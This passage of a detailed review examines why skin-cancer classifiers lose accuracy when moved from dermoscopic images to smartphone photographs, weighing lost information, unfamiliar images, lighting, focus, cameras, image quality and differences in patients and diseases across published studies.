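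Even on the most likely interpretation, the gap of 0.208 is surprisingly large. It is more than twice Moleanalyzer pro's total drop in Heidelberg (0.086), which combined the effects of lost information and unfamiliarity. Differences in the lesions and training sets must explain some of the gap, and an estimate from 119 lesions is imprecise. The small sample also makes the lower AUC after training on pairs weak evidence that adding photographs does harm.

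A single AUC can also hide that each kind of image suits different lesions. In *Expert-Level Diagnosis of Nonpigmented Skin Cancer by Combined Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019), Philipp Tschandl's group studied lesions without the brown structures that dermoscopy is best known for showing. They trained networks on 7,895 dermoscopic images and 5,829 close-ups of lesions removed at one skin cancer clinic. According to Vollmer and colleagues, the dermoscopic network was better at diagnosing malignant lesions and the close-up network at diagnosing benign ones.

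Moleanalyzer pro similarly detected more cancers in dermoscopic images and correctly identified more benign lesions in photographs. Part of this difference may come from what the photographs show, rather than from unfamiliar images lowering the classifier's scores, because the close-up network in Tschandl's study was trained on close-ups and still did better on benign lesions.

The group then merged the two networks by gradient boosting, which builds a series of small decision rules, each correcting errors left by the ones before it (MedUni Vienna, 2019). On 2,072 new cases, the merged classifier had an AUC of 0.742, compared with 0.695 for 95 human readers, 62 of them board-certified dermatologists. At the readers' average specificity of 51.3%, it detected 80.5% of the cancers, compared with 77.6% for the readers. It named the exact disease in 37.6% of cases. Readers with more than ten years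 of dermoscopy experience did so in 40.0%, a difference that could be due to chance.

The merged classifier was trained on both kinds of image and used both views of each lesion, but its AUC was still below the 0.780 that Moleanalyzer pro reached on photographs alone. The lesions in the Vienna study were harder to classify, so the two-by-two table can't treat AUCs from different studies as comparable.

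### Three views of the same lesion

Researchers at Stanford and the Cleveland Clinic built the MRA-MIDAS dataset, which contains different views of the same lesions. *Multimodal Image Dataset for AI-based Skin Cancer (MIDAS) Benchmarking* (Chiou, Omiye and colleagues, 2024) describes the dataset and reports how four existing classifiers performed on it. The researchers enrolled 796 patients between 2020 and 2023, most of them at general dermatology clinics. Each had a lesion that a dermatologist wanted to biopsy or had found worrying in a remote consultation.

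Clinic staff photographed each lesion from 30 cm and from 15 cm with an iPhone, iPad or iPod touch, without flash, and also took a dermoscopic image. The dataset contains 3,830 images of 1,290 lesions. Patients or their family doctors sent in 260 of the images, but only 13 of these entered the main analysis, which covered the 1,046 lesions with a biopsy result. The findings therefore concern photographs taken by staff on Apple devices. Only 16.8% of the patients had medium or dark skin (Fitzpatrick types III to VI).

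DeepDerm is the most useful of the four classifiers for separating the two causes because its developers trained it on both dermoscopic images and ordinary photographs, so neither kind should have been completely unfamiliar to it.

| View | Malignant lesions that DeepDerm recognised |
|---|---|
| Photograph from 30 cm | 17% |
| Photograph from 15 cm | 30% |
| Dermoscopic image | 37% |

Moving the phone closer added 13 percentage points, and switching from the closer photograph to dermoscopy added another 7. At half the distance, a lesion is twice as wide in the frame and covers four times as many pixels. Some of the apparent benefit of a dermatoscope may therefore come from magnification, which a phone user can partly get by moving closer, as long as the lens still focuses.

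The gain from moving closer is also better supported than the gain from switching to dermoscopy. Both DeepDerm and ModelDerm, a classifier trained only on photographs, were more accurate on both benign and malignant lesions at 15 cm than at 30 cm. Switching DeepDerm from 15 cm photographs to dermoscopic images slightly lowered its specificity and hardly changed its overall accuracy, so the switch may mainly have made it more likely to classify lesions as malignant. Training on both kinds of image also doesn't guarantee that a classifier is equally familiar with them. If few of DeepDerm's training photographs were taken from as far away as 30 cm, unfamiliarity contributed to the 17%.

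Even 37% is poor compared with the 78.4% of cancers that the Stanford dermatologists who ordered the biopsies recognised as malignant with their first-choice diagnosis. They also correctly judged 80.0% of the benign lesions to be benign. They had the large advantage of seeing the patient in person. Still, most of these cancers were recognisable before biopsy, and DeepDerm missed most of them in every view, usually labelling them as inflammation. That looks like a failure to cope with the range of diseases in a general clinic, which a better camera would not fix.

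Chiou and colleagues also found that ModelDerm did worse on dermoscopic images than on photographs, the reverse of the Heidelberg shift. This is strong evidence that unfamiliarity matters, because the dermoscopic images showed structures below the skin surface that the photographs did not. Framing may also have contributed, since ModelDerm first searches the picture for a lesion, and a dermoscopic image includes little normal skin around it. The narrow field removes some information too, but probably less than dermoscopy adds.

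### Declines without a change of image type

All four classifiers did worse on MIDAS than in earlier tests, though not on every measure. Chiou and colleagues kept the classifiers' original thresholds and did not train them further.

| Classifier | Trained on | Earlier result | Result on MIDAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADAE (melanoma or not) | Dermoscopic images | AUC 0.857, sensitivity 96.8% | AUC 0.82, sensitivity 96.9%, specificity 13.1% |
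| HCI (seven diagnoses; figures for cancer) | Dermoscopic images | Sensitivity 58.7%, specificity 93.3% | Sensitivity 58.2%, specificity 77.5% |
| ModelDerm (malignant or benign) | Photographs | AUC 0.86, sensitivity 62.7%, specificity 90.0% | AUC 0.68, sensitivity 46.8%, specificity 79.0% |
| DeepDerm (benign, malignant or inflammatory) | Both | Accuracy 72.1% | Accuracy 43.3% |

ADAE and HCI were tested only on dermoscopic images here, and ModelDerm's figures come from photographs, so each classifier's performance dropped on the type of image it was trained on. When a study trains a classifier on a public collection of dermoscopic images and tests it on a separate collection of photographs, some of the drop would probably have occurred even if both collections had contained the same type of image.

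ADAE's problem was largely its threshold. Its developers had set the threshold to catch at least 95% of melanomas, and ADAE still did, but it also flagged 87% of the other lesions. They intended ADAE for lesions that a doctor already suspects are melanoma. When Chiou and colleagues tested it only on moles, melanomas and related growths, its specificity rose only from about 13% to 17.0%.

HCI did worse than its reported accuracy suggests. Chiou and colleagues give its overall accuracy as 84.2% and call this similar to the original 80.3%. But *A systematic review and meta-analysis of artificial intelligence versus clinicians* records an average sensitivity across the seven diagnoses of only 43.3%, compared with 77.7% in the original test. Given the mix of lesions in MIDAS, a classifier that diagnosed 84% of them correctly would have an average sensitivity of at least 55%. So the 84.2% is probably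 the average of seven yes-or-no accuracies, each of which counts every correct "not this disease" as a correct answer. If so, the figure implies that HCI gave the right diagnosis for about 45% of the images.

There were 27 lesions that all four classifiers got wrong in every image tested. Twenty of them were basal cell carcinomas or very early squamous cell carcinomas. The dermatologists were right about 14 of the 27, so about half of these lesions were hard for doctors as well.

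### Putting both views together

If photographs and dermoscopic images contain different information, a classifier that uses both should beat one that uses only one of them. Chiou and colleagues tested this by combining ADAE's score for the dermoscopic image with ModelDerm's scores for the two photographs. They included only moles, melanomas and related growths.

One combination weighted the three scores equally, and another gave ADAE half the weight. Both were 75% accurate, compared with 37% for ADAE alone and 74% for ModelDerm alone. A program that called every lesion benign would also be 75% accurate, because only 93 of the 369 biopsied lesions of this type were melanomas.

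A more careful combination used logistic regression, a standard statistical method, to learn how much weight to give each score. On lesions held back for testing, it had an AUC of 0.86, an accuracy of 82% and a specificity of 96%. If a quarter of those lesions were melanomas, as in the whole group, the figures imply that it caught only about 40% of them at the chosen threshold, though a lower threshold would catch more. The study doesn't establish that the photographs added anything, because the confidence interval for the AUC (0.76 to 0.94) includes the 0.82 that ADAE reached alone on the full range of lesions.

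PanDerm, a newer classifier introduced in *A General-Purpose Multimodal Foundation Model for Dermatology* (2024), is a large network that developers can adapt to many skin-related tasks. A study in *JAMA Dermatology* compared a version that used only dermoscopic images with one that also used close-ups and patient details, according to The ASCO Post's *Expert Dermatologists Outperform AI Foundation Models in Real-World Skin Cancer Diagnosis*. The dermoscopy-only version was the best at telling benign from malignant lesions, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82 and a specificity of 94%, according to Dermatology Times' *Real-World Study Finds Experienced Dermatologists Outperform AI in Skin Cancer Diagnosis* (2026). Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, so this version's sensitivity must have been about 70%. Adding close-ups and patient details did not improve balanced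 accuracy, though it may have helped in other ways.

### How much dermoscopy helps doctors

Dermatologists train and work with both views, so unfamiliarity should affect them less than it affects a classifier trained on dermoscopy. The difference in their diagnostic performance between dermoscopic images and close-ups is therefore another estimate of how much information close-ups lose. In the study by Müller and colleagues, close-ups lowered sensitivity and raised specificity for both the readers and Moleanalyzer pro, but both changes were less than half as large for the readers.

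If readers' suspicion follows bell curves of equal width for benign and malignant lesions, their results correspond to AUCs of about 0.85 with dermoscopic images and 0.81 with close-ups. That is a drop of about 0.04, compared with 0.086 for the classifier. By this rough estimate, missing information explains about half of the classifier's drop and unfamiliarity explains the other half.

The split could easily be wrong, because the two studies used different lesions and people don't read images as networks do. About 41% of the readers were in the lowest expertise group, and novices can't use everything a dermatoscope reveals. Moleanalyzer pro, with its large training set, may be closer to an expert, who loses more without a dermatoscope. If so, missing information could account for well over half of the drop.

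Müller and colleagues also measured how much a second view improved readers' accuracy. Readers who started with the close-up became 5.7% more accurate after seeing the dermoscopic image, and those who started with the dermoscopic image became 2.6% more accurate after seeing the close-up. Their final accuracy was about the same in either order.

The averages hide opposite effects on melanomas and nevi. Each odds ratio in this table is the number of wrong answers that the second image corrected for every correct answer it made wrong.

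| Lesion or reader | Dermoscopic image added | Close-up added |
|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | 3.54 | 1.17 (could be chance) |
| Basal cell carcinoma | 2.35 | 1.21 (could be chance) |
| Nevus | 0.63 | 2.29 |
| Readers with low expertise | 1.25 | 1.42 |
| Readers with medium expertise | 1.67 | 1.63 |
| Readers with high expertise | 1.69 | 1.21 (could be chance) |

For nevi, dermoscopy led readers to change about 16 correct answers to wrong ones for every 10 wrong answers they corrected, and seeing the close-up afterwards reversed much of this loss. Müller and colleagues think that dermoscopy shows subtle features that inexperienced readers mistake for melanoma, while a close-up shows fewer details to misread. Unclear moles may also have been overrepresented because most of the lesions had been sent to a pathologist. However, the researchers did add nevi that experts or long follow-up had shown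 to be benign. The readers also knew that they would see a second image, which may have affected their first answers.

Extra detail is useful only after training in what it means, and ModelDerm had no training on dermoscopic images.

### Does learning transfer in only one direction?

Vollmer and colleagues argue that learning carries over from detailed images to plain ones but not the other way round. In terms of the two-by-two table, a dermoscopy-trained classifier should do nearly as well on photographs as one trained on photographs, and a photograph-trained classifier should do badly on dermoscopic images. This is how far published AUCs fill the table:

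| | Tested on dermoscopic images | Tested on close-up photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on dermoscopic images | Vollmer and colleagues: 0.866. Chiou and colleagues: 0.82 (ADAE, melanoma only). Rios-Duarte and colleagues: 0.869, if tested on dermoscopic images | Vollmer and colleagues: 0.780, same lesions |
| Trained on close-up photographs | Chiou and colleagues: ModelDerm, worse than on photographs | Chiou and colleagues: 0.68 (ModelDerm). Rios-Duarte and colleagues: 0.661, if tested on photographs |

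Subtracting results across studies doesn't give a sensible estimate of the effect of lost information. Subtracting ModelDerm's 0.68 from Moleanalyzer pro's 0.866 would attribute about 0.19 to lost information, more than twice the drop to be explained, leaving a negative amount for unfamiliarity.

Reasonable evidence suggests that some learning carries over from dermoscopy to photographs. Moleanalyzer pro's 0.780 is far above chance. The network in *A convolutional neural network trained with dermoscopic images* (Brinker, Hekler and colleagues, 2019) matched dermatologists on photographs after training on 12,378 dermoscopic images. At the dermatologists' average sensitivity, its specificity ranged from 47.5% to 86.25%, so its small average advantage over them means little, but it clearly had not failed. Neither study included a classifier trained on photographs, which might have done much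 better on the same pictures.

ModelDerm's decline on dermoscopic images fits the other half of the claim. Moleanalyzer pro also declined on unfamiliar images, but those showed less than the images it was trained on, whereas ModelDerm lost accuracy on images that showed more. That makes the move from photographs to dermoscopic images look more harmful than the reverse. The comparison does not show that it is, because the two products had different training sets and were tested on different patients.

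Vollmer and colleagues rely heavily on the experiment by Rios-Duarte's group. If each classifier in that experiment was tested on the kind of image it was trained on, the results are evidence about the effect of lost information but not of unfamiliar images. For the same reason, the separate networks in Tschandl's study can't settle which of the two causes the failure.

Oyedeji tested all four combinations, and his results contradict the claim that transfer works in only one direction. They aren't decisive, because his training collections weren't matched. Still, they are reason enough to treat one-way transfer as a hypothesis that nobody has properly tested, and as a weak basis for deciding which images to collect.

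There is better evidence that training can recover part of what a classifier loses on photographs. *MIFR* (2026) used paired images to train a network to produce similar features for dermoscopic and ordinary images of the same lesion. On PAD-UFES-20, a set of smartphone photographs taken by clinical teams in Brazil, the network's AUC was more than 7.8% higher than the basic model's. Both models were tested on the same photographs, so the basic model had failed to use some of the information in them.

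## How do lighting, focus, framing and the camera change the result?

Lighting, focus, framing and camera can all vary between close-up photographs. Researchers have measured the effect of the camera fairly well by imaging the same lesions with several devices. The evidence on lighting, focus and framing is weaker, partly because they usually change together in real photographs.

### Lighting and colour

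A warm lamp raises the red values in a picture relative to the blue ones, and white balance often corrects this only in part. The remaining tint matters because pigment looks brown near the surface of the skin and grey or blue when it lies deeper. Uneven light also causes shadows across the lesion, which add edges that aren't in the skin, and glare, which hides texture.

Dugonik, Golob and colleagues (2025) measured cameras' colour errors in *Optimizing Digital Image Quality for Improved Skin Cancer Detection*. They photographed a chart of 24 known colours under studio lights close to daylight, and again through a handheld dermatoscope with its own lamp. They scored each colour with the CIEDE2000 formula, which combines errors in lightness, saturation and hue into one number. People can see a difference of about 1 on this scale.

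| Camera | Average colour error, studio light | Average colour error, dermatoscope |
|---|---|---|
| Canon EOS 5D III | 6.2 | 9.6 |
| Canon EOS R7 | 6.3 | 8.7 |
| Sony A7 III | 7.3 | 11.5 |
| Samsung Galaxy S24 | 9.6 | 12.1 |
| iPhone 13 | 11.8 | 12.3 |

The chart stayed the same, so differences in the first column come from the camera. The phones did worst, but every device did worse through the dermatoscope than without it. The dermatoscope's lamp gives off little red light. On a 100-point index of how well cameras reproduce colours under a given lamp, it scored 61 and the iPhone's lamp scored 96.

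A classifier needs colours like those in its training images, even if they are inaccurate. In the study by Dugonik and colleagues, the largest colour errors came from a professional dermoscopy camera, the Medicam 1000s. They suspect that its maker exaggerates differences between shades on purpose. If a network were trained on this camera's pictures, correct colours might not match its training data. The study did not test a classifier, so we can't tell from the chart errors how many diagnoses would change.

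*What Else Can Fool Deep Learning?* (2019) found that incorrect white balance alone reduced classifiers' accuracy by about 6%, but it tested general photographs, not images of skin. The loss could be larger for skin lesions, where the diagnosis can depend on shades of brown, or smaller if a classifier's developers had varied the colours during training.

Some developers try to remove the tint with colour constancy, software that estimates the colour of the lamp from the picture and corrects for it. A common method is Shades of Gray, which *Supervised Saliency Map Driven Segmentation of the Lesions in Dermoscopic Images* (2017) sets out in full. For each of the three colour channels, the software calculates

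(average of valueᵖ)^(1/p)

over all the pixels. With p = 1 this is the ordinary average, and a higher p gives bright pixels more weight. The usual choice for dermoscopic images is p = 6. The software then rescales the channels so that the three results are equal. If they were 200 for red, 160 for green and 120 for blue, it would multiply the channels by about 0.82, 1.02 and 1.36, and all three results would become 163. Like a phone's white balance, it can't tell a reddish lamp from reddish skin.

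Catarina Barata's group compared four colour-constancy methods on dermoscopic images. *Issues in Melanoma Detection* reports that the methods raised a melanoma classifier's sensitivity and specificity, and that Shades of Gray worked best. Only the colours had changed, so the improvement is good evidence that colour differences between dermoscopic images cause errors. A newer method, DermoCC-GAN, learns the correction from examples, and the review *Generative Adversarial Networks in Dermatology* reports that it outperforms the traditional formulas.

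There is less evidence for phones. *Automatic skin disease diagnosis using deep learning* describes a classifier for photographs taken with different smartphones under different lamps, all color-corrected with Shades of Gray. The classifier correctly separated normal from abnormal skin in 59 of 60 test images, but that result alone doesn't show whether the correction helped.

Lighting can also distort checks of whether a classifier works equally well on light and dark skin. Image collections rarely include measurements of skin colour, so researchers often estimate it from the pixels. *Skin Color Measurement from Dermatoscopic Images* (2025) tested such estimates on synthetic dermoscopic images and found that methods based on small patches of skin had substantial errors that depended on the lighting.

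### Focus

Blur mixes each pixel with its neighbours. Broad areas of colour remain visible, but thin lines, small dots and sharp borders fade. Poor focus can therefore hide the pigment network in a dermoscopic image, or fine skin scale and surface texture in a photograph.

The effect of blur depends on how much the software shrinks the picture. Shrinking a photograph from 4,000 pixels wide to 224 merges about 18 original pixels into one across the width, so a blur 9 pixels wide hardly changes what the network receives. If the photograph is first cropped to a lesion 450 pixels wide, the same blur covers about four of the 224 pixels.

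Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues (2026), in *When AI and Experts Agree on Error*, studied dermoscopic images that multiple classifiers get wrong. They trained five network designs on rotating parts of the ISIC 2019 set so they could test every image on networks that had not trained on it. All five designs misclassified 823 images, whereas unrelated errors would have produced about three at most. Six dermatologists then reviewed 190 difficult images and 80 that every network had classified correctly. Of the 270, 18 were too blurred or otherwise too poor for the dermatologists to diagnose comfortably, and such images were more common in the difficult group.

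Image quality appears to play a smaller role in the errors than Cino and colleagues suggest when they call it a primary driver. Even if all 18 poor images were in the difficult group, they would make up less than a tenth of it. The dermatologists matched the recorded diagnosis in only 29.6% of their assessments of the difficult images, compared with 66.2% for the others, so many of these lesions probably look misleading even in a sharp picture. Comparing the blurred and sharp images also doesn't isolate the effect of blur, because they show different lesions.

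### Framing and distance

A network's first filters each cover a fixed number of pixels. A streak that fills one filter when the camera is 15 cm away fills only half of it at 30 cm, and may no longer produce the same feature. Moving the lesion sideways usually matters less, because the network applies the same filters across the whole picture, unless the edge of the frame cuts off part of the lesion's border. A second mole in the frame can also distort the result, because the classifier gives one score for the whole picture.

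Resizing can also distort the lesion. Many phone pictures have a 4:3 aspect ratio, and squeezing one into a square makes a round mole a quarter narrower in one direction. *DermAI* (Bezerra, Thyago and colleagues, 2025) describes a clinic app that avoids this by showing the user a square crop before the picture is taken. The app also calls for a distance of about 5 cm between the phone and the skin.

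The clearest measurement of the effect of distance comes from the study by Chiou and colleagues, in which DeepDerm recognised more cancers in photographs taken from 15 cm than in photographs of the same lesions taken from 30 cm. The comparison nearly isolates that effect, although moving closer can also change the shadows and focus.

### The camera

Two phones in the same place can still produce different pictures because their lenses, sensors and software differ. Putting a dermoscopic lens in front of each camera helps isolate these differences, because the lens supplies its own light and fixes the distance. Phillips, Marsden and colleagues did this in *Assessment of Accuracy of an Artificial Intelligence Algorithm to Detect Melanoma* (2019), with 514 patients at seven UK hospitals who each had at least one suspicious pigmented lesion due for biopsy. They took dermoscopic images with an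 iPhone 6s, a Galaxy S6 and a professional digital camera, and a classifier called DERM scored the images for melanoma.

Among biopsied lesions, the AUC was 0.901 with the iPhone, 0.858 with the Galaxy and 0.869 with the professional camera. The confidence intervals overlap widely, so chance could explain the differences, and there is no sign that the more expensive camera helped. Including the harmless-looking control lesions raised the AUC by 0.049 to 0.080, depending on the camera. The choice of lesions therefore affected the AUC more than the choice of camera, which changed it by at most 0.043.

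The comparison between cameras is imperfect because the classifier may not have scored exactly the same lesions from each one. Phillips and colleagues list 849 images as missing or unsuitable. They had also used 286 of the trial's images to train the classifier. If most of those came from the iPhone, that training could explain the iPhone's small lead.

*Effectiveness of an image analyzing AI-based Digital Health Technology* (Marsden, Morgan and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment with a later version of DERM and three phones, two iPhones and a Galaxy, each fitted with the same model of dermoscopic lens. It covered 611 suspicious lesions at four UK hospital trusts, and nearly 97% of the lesions in the main analysis had an image from every phone. For squamous cell carcinoma, the AUC among biopsied lesions was about 0.89 with both iPhones and 0.85 with the Galaxy. For basal cell carcinoma,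 it was between 0.87 and 0.90 with all three phones.

The number of false alarms varied more. These counts are derived from the published percentages and cover all lesions at the thresholds the researchers fixed in advance.

| Phone with dermoscopic lens | Cancers missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| iPhone 6S | 11 of 258 | 188 of 322 |
| iPhone 11 | 10 of 253 | 176 of 320 |
| Galaxy S10 | 13 of 257 | 147 of 323 |

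Switching from the iPhone 6S to the Galaxy removed about 41 false alarms and added two missed cancers. The change seems to come mostly from a general fall in scores, which a separate threshold for each phone could correct, as Marsden and colleagues suggest.

The results differed even more between phones for individual lesions. DERM gives each lesion one of several labels, such as melanoma, basal cell carcinoma or benign. The labels matched for 73% of lesions between the two iPhones, but for only 60% to 62% between either iPhone and the Galaxy. Some mismatches were probably between two kinds of cancer, and a small change in score can move a lesion across a threshold. Some could also reflect ordinary variation between shots, but the study doesn't report how often two pictures from the same phone received different labels.

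A new threshold would not fully correct for the differences between cameras. DERM flagged 19 of 22 atypical moles as at least atypical with the iPhone 6S, 13 of 22 with the iPhone 11 and 8 of 21 with the Galaxy. The AUC for these moles also fell, from 0.93 with the iPhone 6S to 0.81 with the Galaxy, so they seem to have been harder to rank correctly from the Galaxy's images. These figures are imprecise because there were so few moles.

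Several employees of Skin Analytics, which makes DERM, co-wrote the 2023 study, but they acknowledge that it missed its main goal, an AUC above 0.9 for both carcinomas. In a newer trial of the company's DERM+ device, the classifier examined only images taken with an iPhone 11 and one model of dermoscopic lens (HealthDay, 2026), so the results can't show whether another phone would do as well.

Both camera comparisons probably understate the differences between phones used without a dermoscopic lens, because those phones have to adjust focus, exposure and white balance to whatever light and background the user provides. Marsden and colleagues also photographed the lesions without the lens, but DERM assessed only the dermoscopic images.

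### Poor, fair and good images from general practice

Images taken outside a research clinic tend to have several faults at once. *Assessing the Generalizability of Deep Learning Models* (Oloruntoba, Vestergaard and colleagues, 2022) tested three networks on 569 images from Danish general practice. After one hour of training, doctors at 50 practices photographed suspicious lesions with an iPhone 6 and a handyscope, a dermoscopic attachment. They took an overview, a close-up and a dermoscopic image of each lesion.

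The networks almost certainly scored the dermoscopic image of each lesion, though the paper doesn't explicitly state which of the three views they scored. The test used one image per lesion, and two of the networks had trained only on dermoscopic images. The results therefore concern dermoscopic images that general practitioners took with a phone, not smartphone photographs.

Three people rated each image as poor, fair or good, and the majority decided. The networks had the same design but different training images.

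| Training images | AUC, poor images | AUC, fair images | AUC, good images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25,331 from many devices | 0.591 | 0.757 | 0.794 |
| 25,331 from one device | 0.735 | 0.795 | 0.864 |
| 177,475 from one device | 0.742 | 0.847 | 0.886 |

All three networks did better as image quality improved, and so did the dermatologists who assessed the same patients remotely. The gap between poor and good images was 0.13 to 0.20, larger than any difference between cameras in the study by Phillips and colleagues. But the group of poor images was small, and the confidence interval for the lowest figure, 0.591, runs from 0.389 to 0.778. The network's performance on poor images could therefore have been no better than chance or nearly as good as on good images.

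The ratings also don't isolate any single fault. Oloruntoba and colleagues mention lesions that were off-centre or partly outside the frame, and images with several lesions. The poor and good images are also of different lesions. A bulky or crusted growth on an awkward part of the body may be hard both to photograph and to diagnose. If so, a better picture would recover only part of the lost performance.

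### Training on images from one device

Oloruntoba and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether a network generalises better after training on images from one device or from many. Training on many devices could help a network ignore the differences between them. But if some devices had photographed mostly cancers and others mostly moles, the network could learn to use the look of each device's images as a clue to the diagnosis, and that clue would fail in a new clinic.

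The ISIC 2019 set supplied the images from many devices, and MoleMap, a company whose patients were in Australia and New Zealand, supplied those from one device. This table shows each network's AUC on images from its own source and on three outside sets.

| Training images | Own source | Denmark | Queensland | ISIC 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25,331 from many devices | 0.950 | 0.759 | 0.850 | 0.763 |
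| 25,331 from one device | 0.877 | 0.831 | 0.864 | 0.815 |
| 177,475 from one device | 0.960 | 0.861 | 0.876 | 0.828 |

The network trained on 177,475 images had an unfair advantage over the ISIC network because it had seven times as many images, some of them close-ups. The smaller MoleMap network is the better comparison because it had the same number of images of each diagnosis as the ISIC network, all of them dermoscopic. It still beat the ISIC network by 0.072 on the Danish images, about 70% of the larger network's lead, so the size of the training set can't be the main explanation.

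The other two sets add less support. On the Queensland images, the smaller MoleMap network led by only 0.014, which could easily be chance. The ISIC 2020 result is hard to interpret because the paper gives two counts of malignant images in that set, 584 and 5,995.

The two collections in the matched comparison also differ in more than the number of devices. They contain different patients, and biopsies confirmed very few of the MoleMap diagnoses. Oloruntoba and colleagues acknowledge that the MoleMap images may have been of better quality. Their experiment compares only two collections, which is too few to establish that uniform training images are generally better. In Oyedeji's results, by contrast, networks trained on varied smartphone photographs generalised better.

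### From one set of phone photographs to another

A classifier trained on smartphone photographs can still fail on photographs from other phones and clinics. Bezerra and colleagues trained several networks on PAD-UFES-20 and on photographs from their own app, DermAI. Medical students took the DermAI photographs with various smartphones during consultations at a university hospital in Pernambuco, Brazil. The researchers also tested the networks on DDI, a small set of clinical photographs chosen to include diverse skin tones.

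The table shows average accuracy at choosing among six diagnoses. Random guessing would be right about 17% of the time.

| Training photographs | PAD-UFES-20 | DermAI | DDI |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAD-UFES-20 | 74.6% | 49.8% | 16.7% |
| PAD-UFES-20 without low-quality images | 78.2% | 52.0% | 15.8% |
| DermAI | 71.8% | 80.4% | 41.5% |
| PAD-UFES-20 without low-quality images, plus DermAI | 85.1% | 85.1% | 57.0% |

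Networks trained on PAD-UFES-20 lost about 25 percentage points on the DermAI photographs, although clinical teams in Brazil took both sets with smartphones. Networks trained on DermAI did almost as well on PAD-UFES-20 as networks trained on PAD-UFES-20 itself. Bezerra and colleagues credit the DermAI app's controlled capture, which includes an automatic check for blur, bad exposure and compression.

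The paper's filtering experiment suggests that image quality explains little of the 31-point gap between networks trained on PAD-UFES-20 and those trained on DermAI. Using the app's quality check to remove poor photographs from PAD-UFES-20 and then retraining the networks raised accuracy on DermAI by only about two points.

The different mix of diseases probably contributed too. Basal cell carcinoma makes up 37% of PAD-UFES-20 but about 14% of DermAI, so a network trained on PAD-UFES-20 is likely to choose that diagnosis too often on DermAI. The two sets also differ in patients, phones, distance and lighting.

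The DermAI scores may be too high. Bezerra and colleagues describe the set as 3,401 images of 200 lesions, or about 17 images per lesion, and don't say whether they kept all the images of each lesion together when they split the set into training and test images. If they didn't, the networks could have recognised some test lesions from training. The counts for individual diagnoses add up to only 2,728, and two network designs have identical results to four decimal places on three measures, which suggests copying errors. The drop from PAD-UFES-20 to DermAI is too large for such errors to explain, but they may explain the small differences between training sets.

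## How much of the drop comes from different patients and diseases?

Two collections of skin images almost never differ only in how the pictures were taken. When Wantlin and colleagues moved their networks from dermoscopic images to Brazilian smartphone photographs, the country, the years and the level of detail in the diagnostic labels changed too. Patients' ages and skin tones, the mix of diseases and the way doctors reach a diagnosis also usually differ between collections. Each of these differences can lower a classifier's score, or raise it and hide part of the drop caused by changing cameras.

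*Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis*, a systematic review, reports the highest AUCs in specialist settings and the lowest in smartphone settings. But people who check a mole with a phone have different lesions from people referred to a specialist, so that ranking can't show how much of the difference in AUC comes from the phones.

### A drop without a change of camera

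The table describes an invented classifier and two invented clinics, each with 100 cancers.

| Cancer | Cases at the hospital | Cases at the town clinic | Sensitivity, dermoscopic images | Sensitivity, close-up photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | 60 | 10 | 90% | 70% |
| Basal cell carcinoma | 30 | 50 | 80% | 70% |
| Squamous cell carcinoma | 10 | 40 | 50% | 50% |

Suppose both clinics use dermoscopic images, and the classifier has the same sensitivity for each disease at both. At the hospital, it detects 54 melanomas, 24 basal cell carcinomas and 5 squamous cell carcinomas, for an overall sensitivity of 83%. At the town clinic, it detects 9, 40 and 20, for an overall sensitivity of 69%. Sensitivity is 14 percentage points lower at the town clinic because more of its patients have squamous cell carcinoma, which the classifier often misses.

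If the town clinic then switches to photographs, sensitivity there falls to 62%, which is 21 points lower than at the hospital with dermoscopic images. By the calculation so far, 14 of those points come from the mix of diseases and 7 from the photographs.

We can also split the drop by changing the image type first. If the hospital had switched to photographs but kept the same patients, its sensitivity would have fallen from 83% to 68%, so 15 points would come from the photographs and only 6 from the case mix. Both calculations are correct. They differ because photographs in this example mainly reduce the detection of melanoma, and so lower sensitivity more where melanoma is common. The share of a drop that comes from case mix therefore depends on which clinic's patients we use for the comparison.

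### Hospital photographs and an internet forum

In 2022, the developers of ModelDerm tested a newer version of the classifier on photographs that doctors had taken in hospitals and on pictures from a Reddit community where people ask about spots that might be melanoma. The community's members took their own pictures, with devices not identified in the study. The developers set the classifier's threshold to give 90% sensitivity on the Korean hospital photographs and kept that threshold for the other sets.

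| Source | Photographs | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean university hospitals | 2,201 | 0.969 | 90.1% | 91.7% |
| Edinburgh | 1,300 | 0.925 | 97.7% | 52.0% |
| Internet forum | 1,282 | 0.800 | 67.5% | 77.0% |

Poor photography seems to explain little of the classifier's fall in AUC on the forum pictures. A program that grades image quality rated 787 of the pictures adequate and 495 inadequate. The AUC was 0.810 for the adequate pictures and 0.784 for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Even for the adequate pictures, the AUC was far below the 0.969 for the Korean hospitals.

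Picture quality had a clearer effect at the fixed threshold. Sensitivity was 74.1% for the adequate pictures and 52.6% for the inadequate ones, while specificity was 73.1% and 82.7%, respectively. This resembles the general fall in scores that Vollmer and colleagues found in Heidelberg, although the inadequate group contained only about 38 cancers.

Six doctors with little or no specialist training also diagnosed the forum pictures, which provides a rough check on whether the poorly photographed lesions were harder to diagnose. The doctors named the right disease in 35.8% of the adequate pictures and 38.4% of the inadequate ones, while the classifier's accuracy fell from 43.2% on the adequate pictures to 32.9% on the inadequate ones. The two groups of lesions were apparently about equally hard for the doctors, so poor image quality probably made the classifier worse at naming the disease.

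The forum and hospital sets also differed in many other ways. Forum members were mostly young and chose which spots to post. Pathologists had confirmed the cancers in the hospital sets, whereas four dermatologists and a plastic surgeon judged the forum cases mainly from the pictures and what people wrote about them. If this panel was wrong about a lesion, a correct answer from the classifier would count as an error. The developers also left out 24 pictures that were too poor or came with too little information for a diagnosis, which may have made the forum set easier to classify than the pictures an app would receive.

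Specificity was 40 points lower on the Edinburgh hospital photographs than on the Korean ones at the same threshold, although doctors took both sets. The Edinburgh collection consists of growths and precancers, while the Korean one covers 133 disorders, including rashes that are easy to tell from cancer. This difference in diseases probably explains much of the gap, though the cameras and patients also differed.

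### Skin tone and rare diseases

*Disparities in Dermatology AI Performance on a Diverse, Curated Clinical Image Set* (Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues, 2022) introduced the DDI collection, which was built to test classifiers on different skin tones. It contains 656 photographs of lesions that doctors at Stanford biopsied between 2010 and 2020. Staff took the photographs from about 15 cm away, usually with a clinic smartphone.

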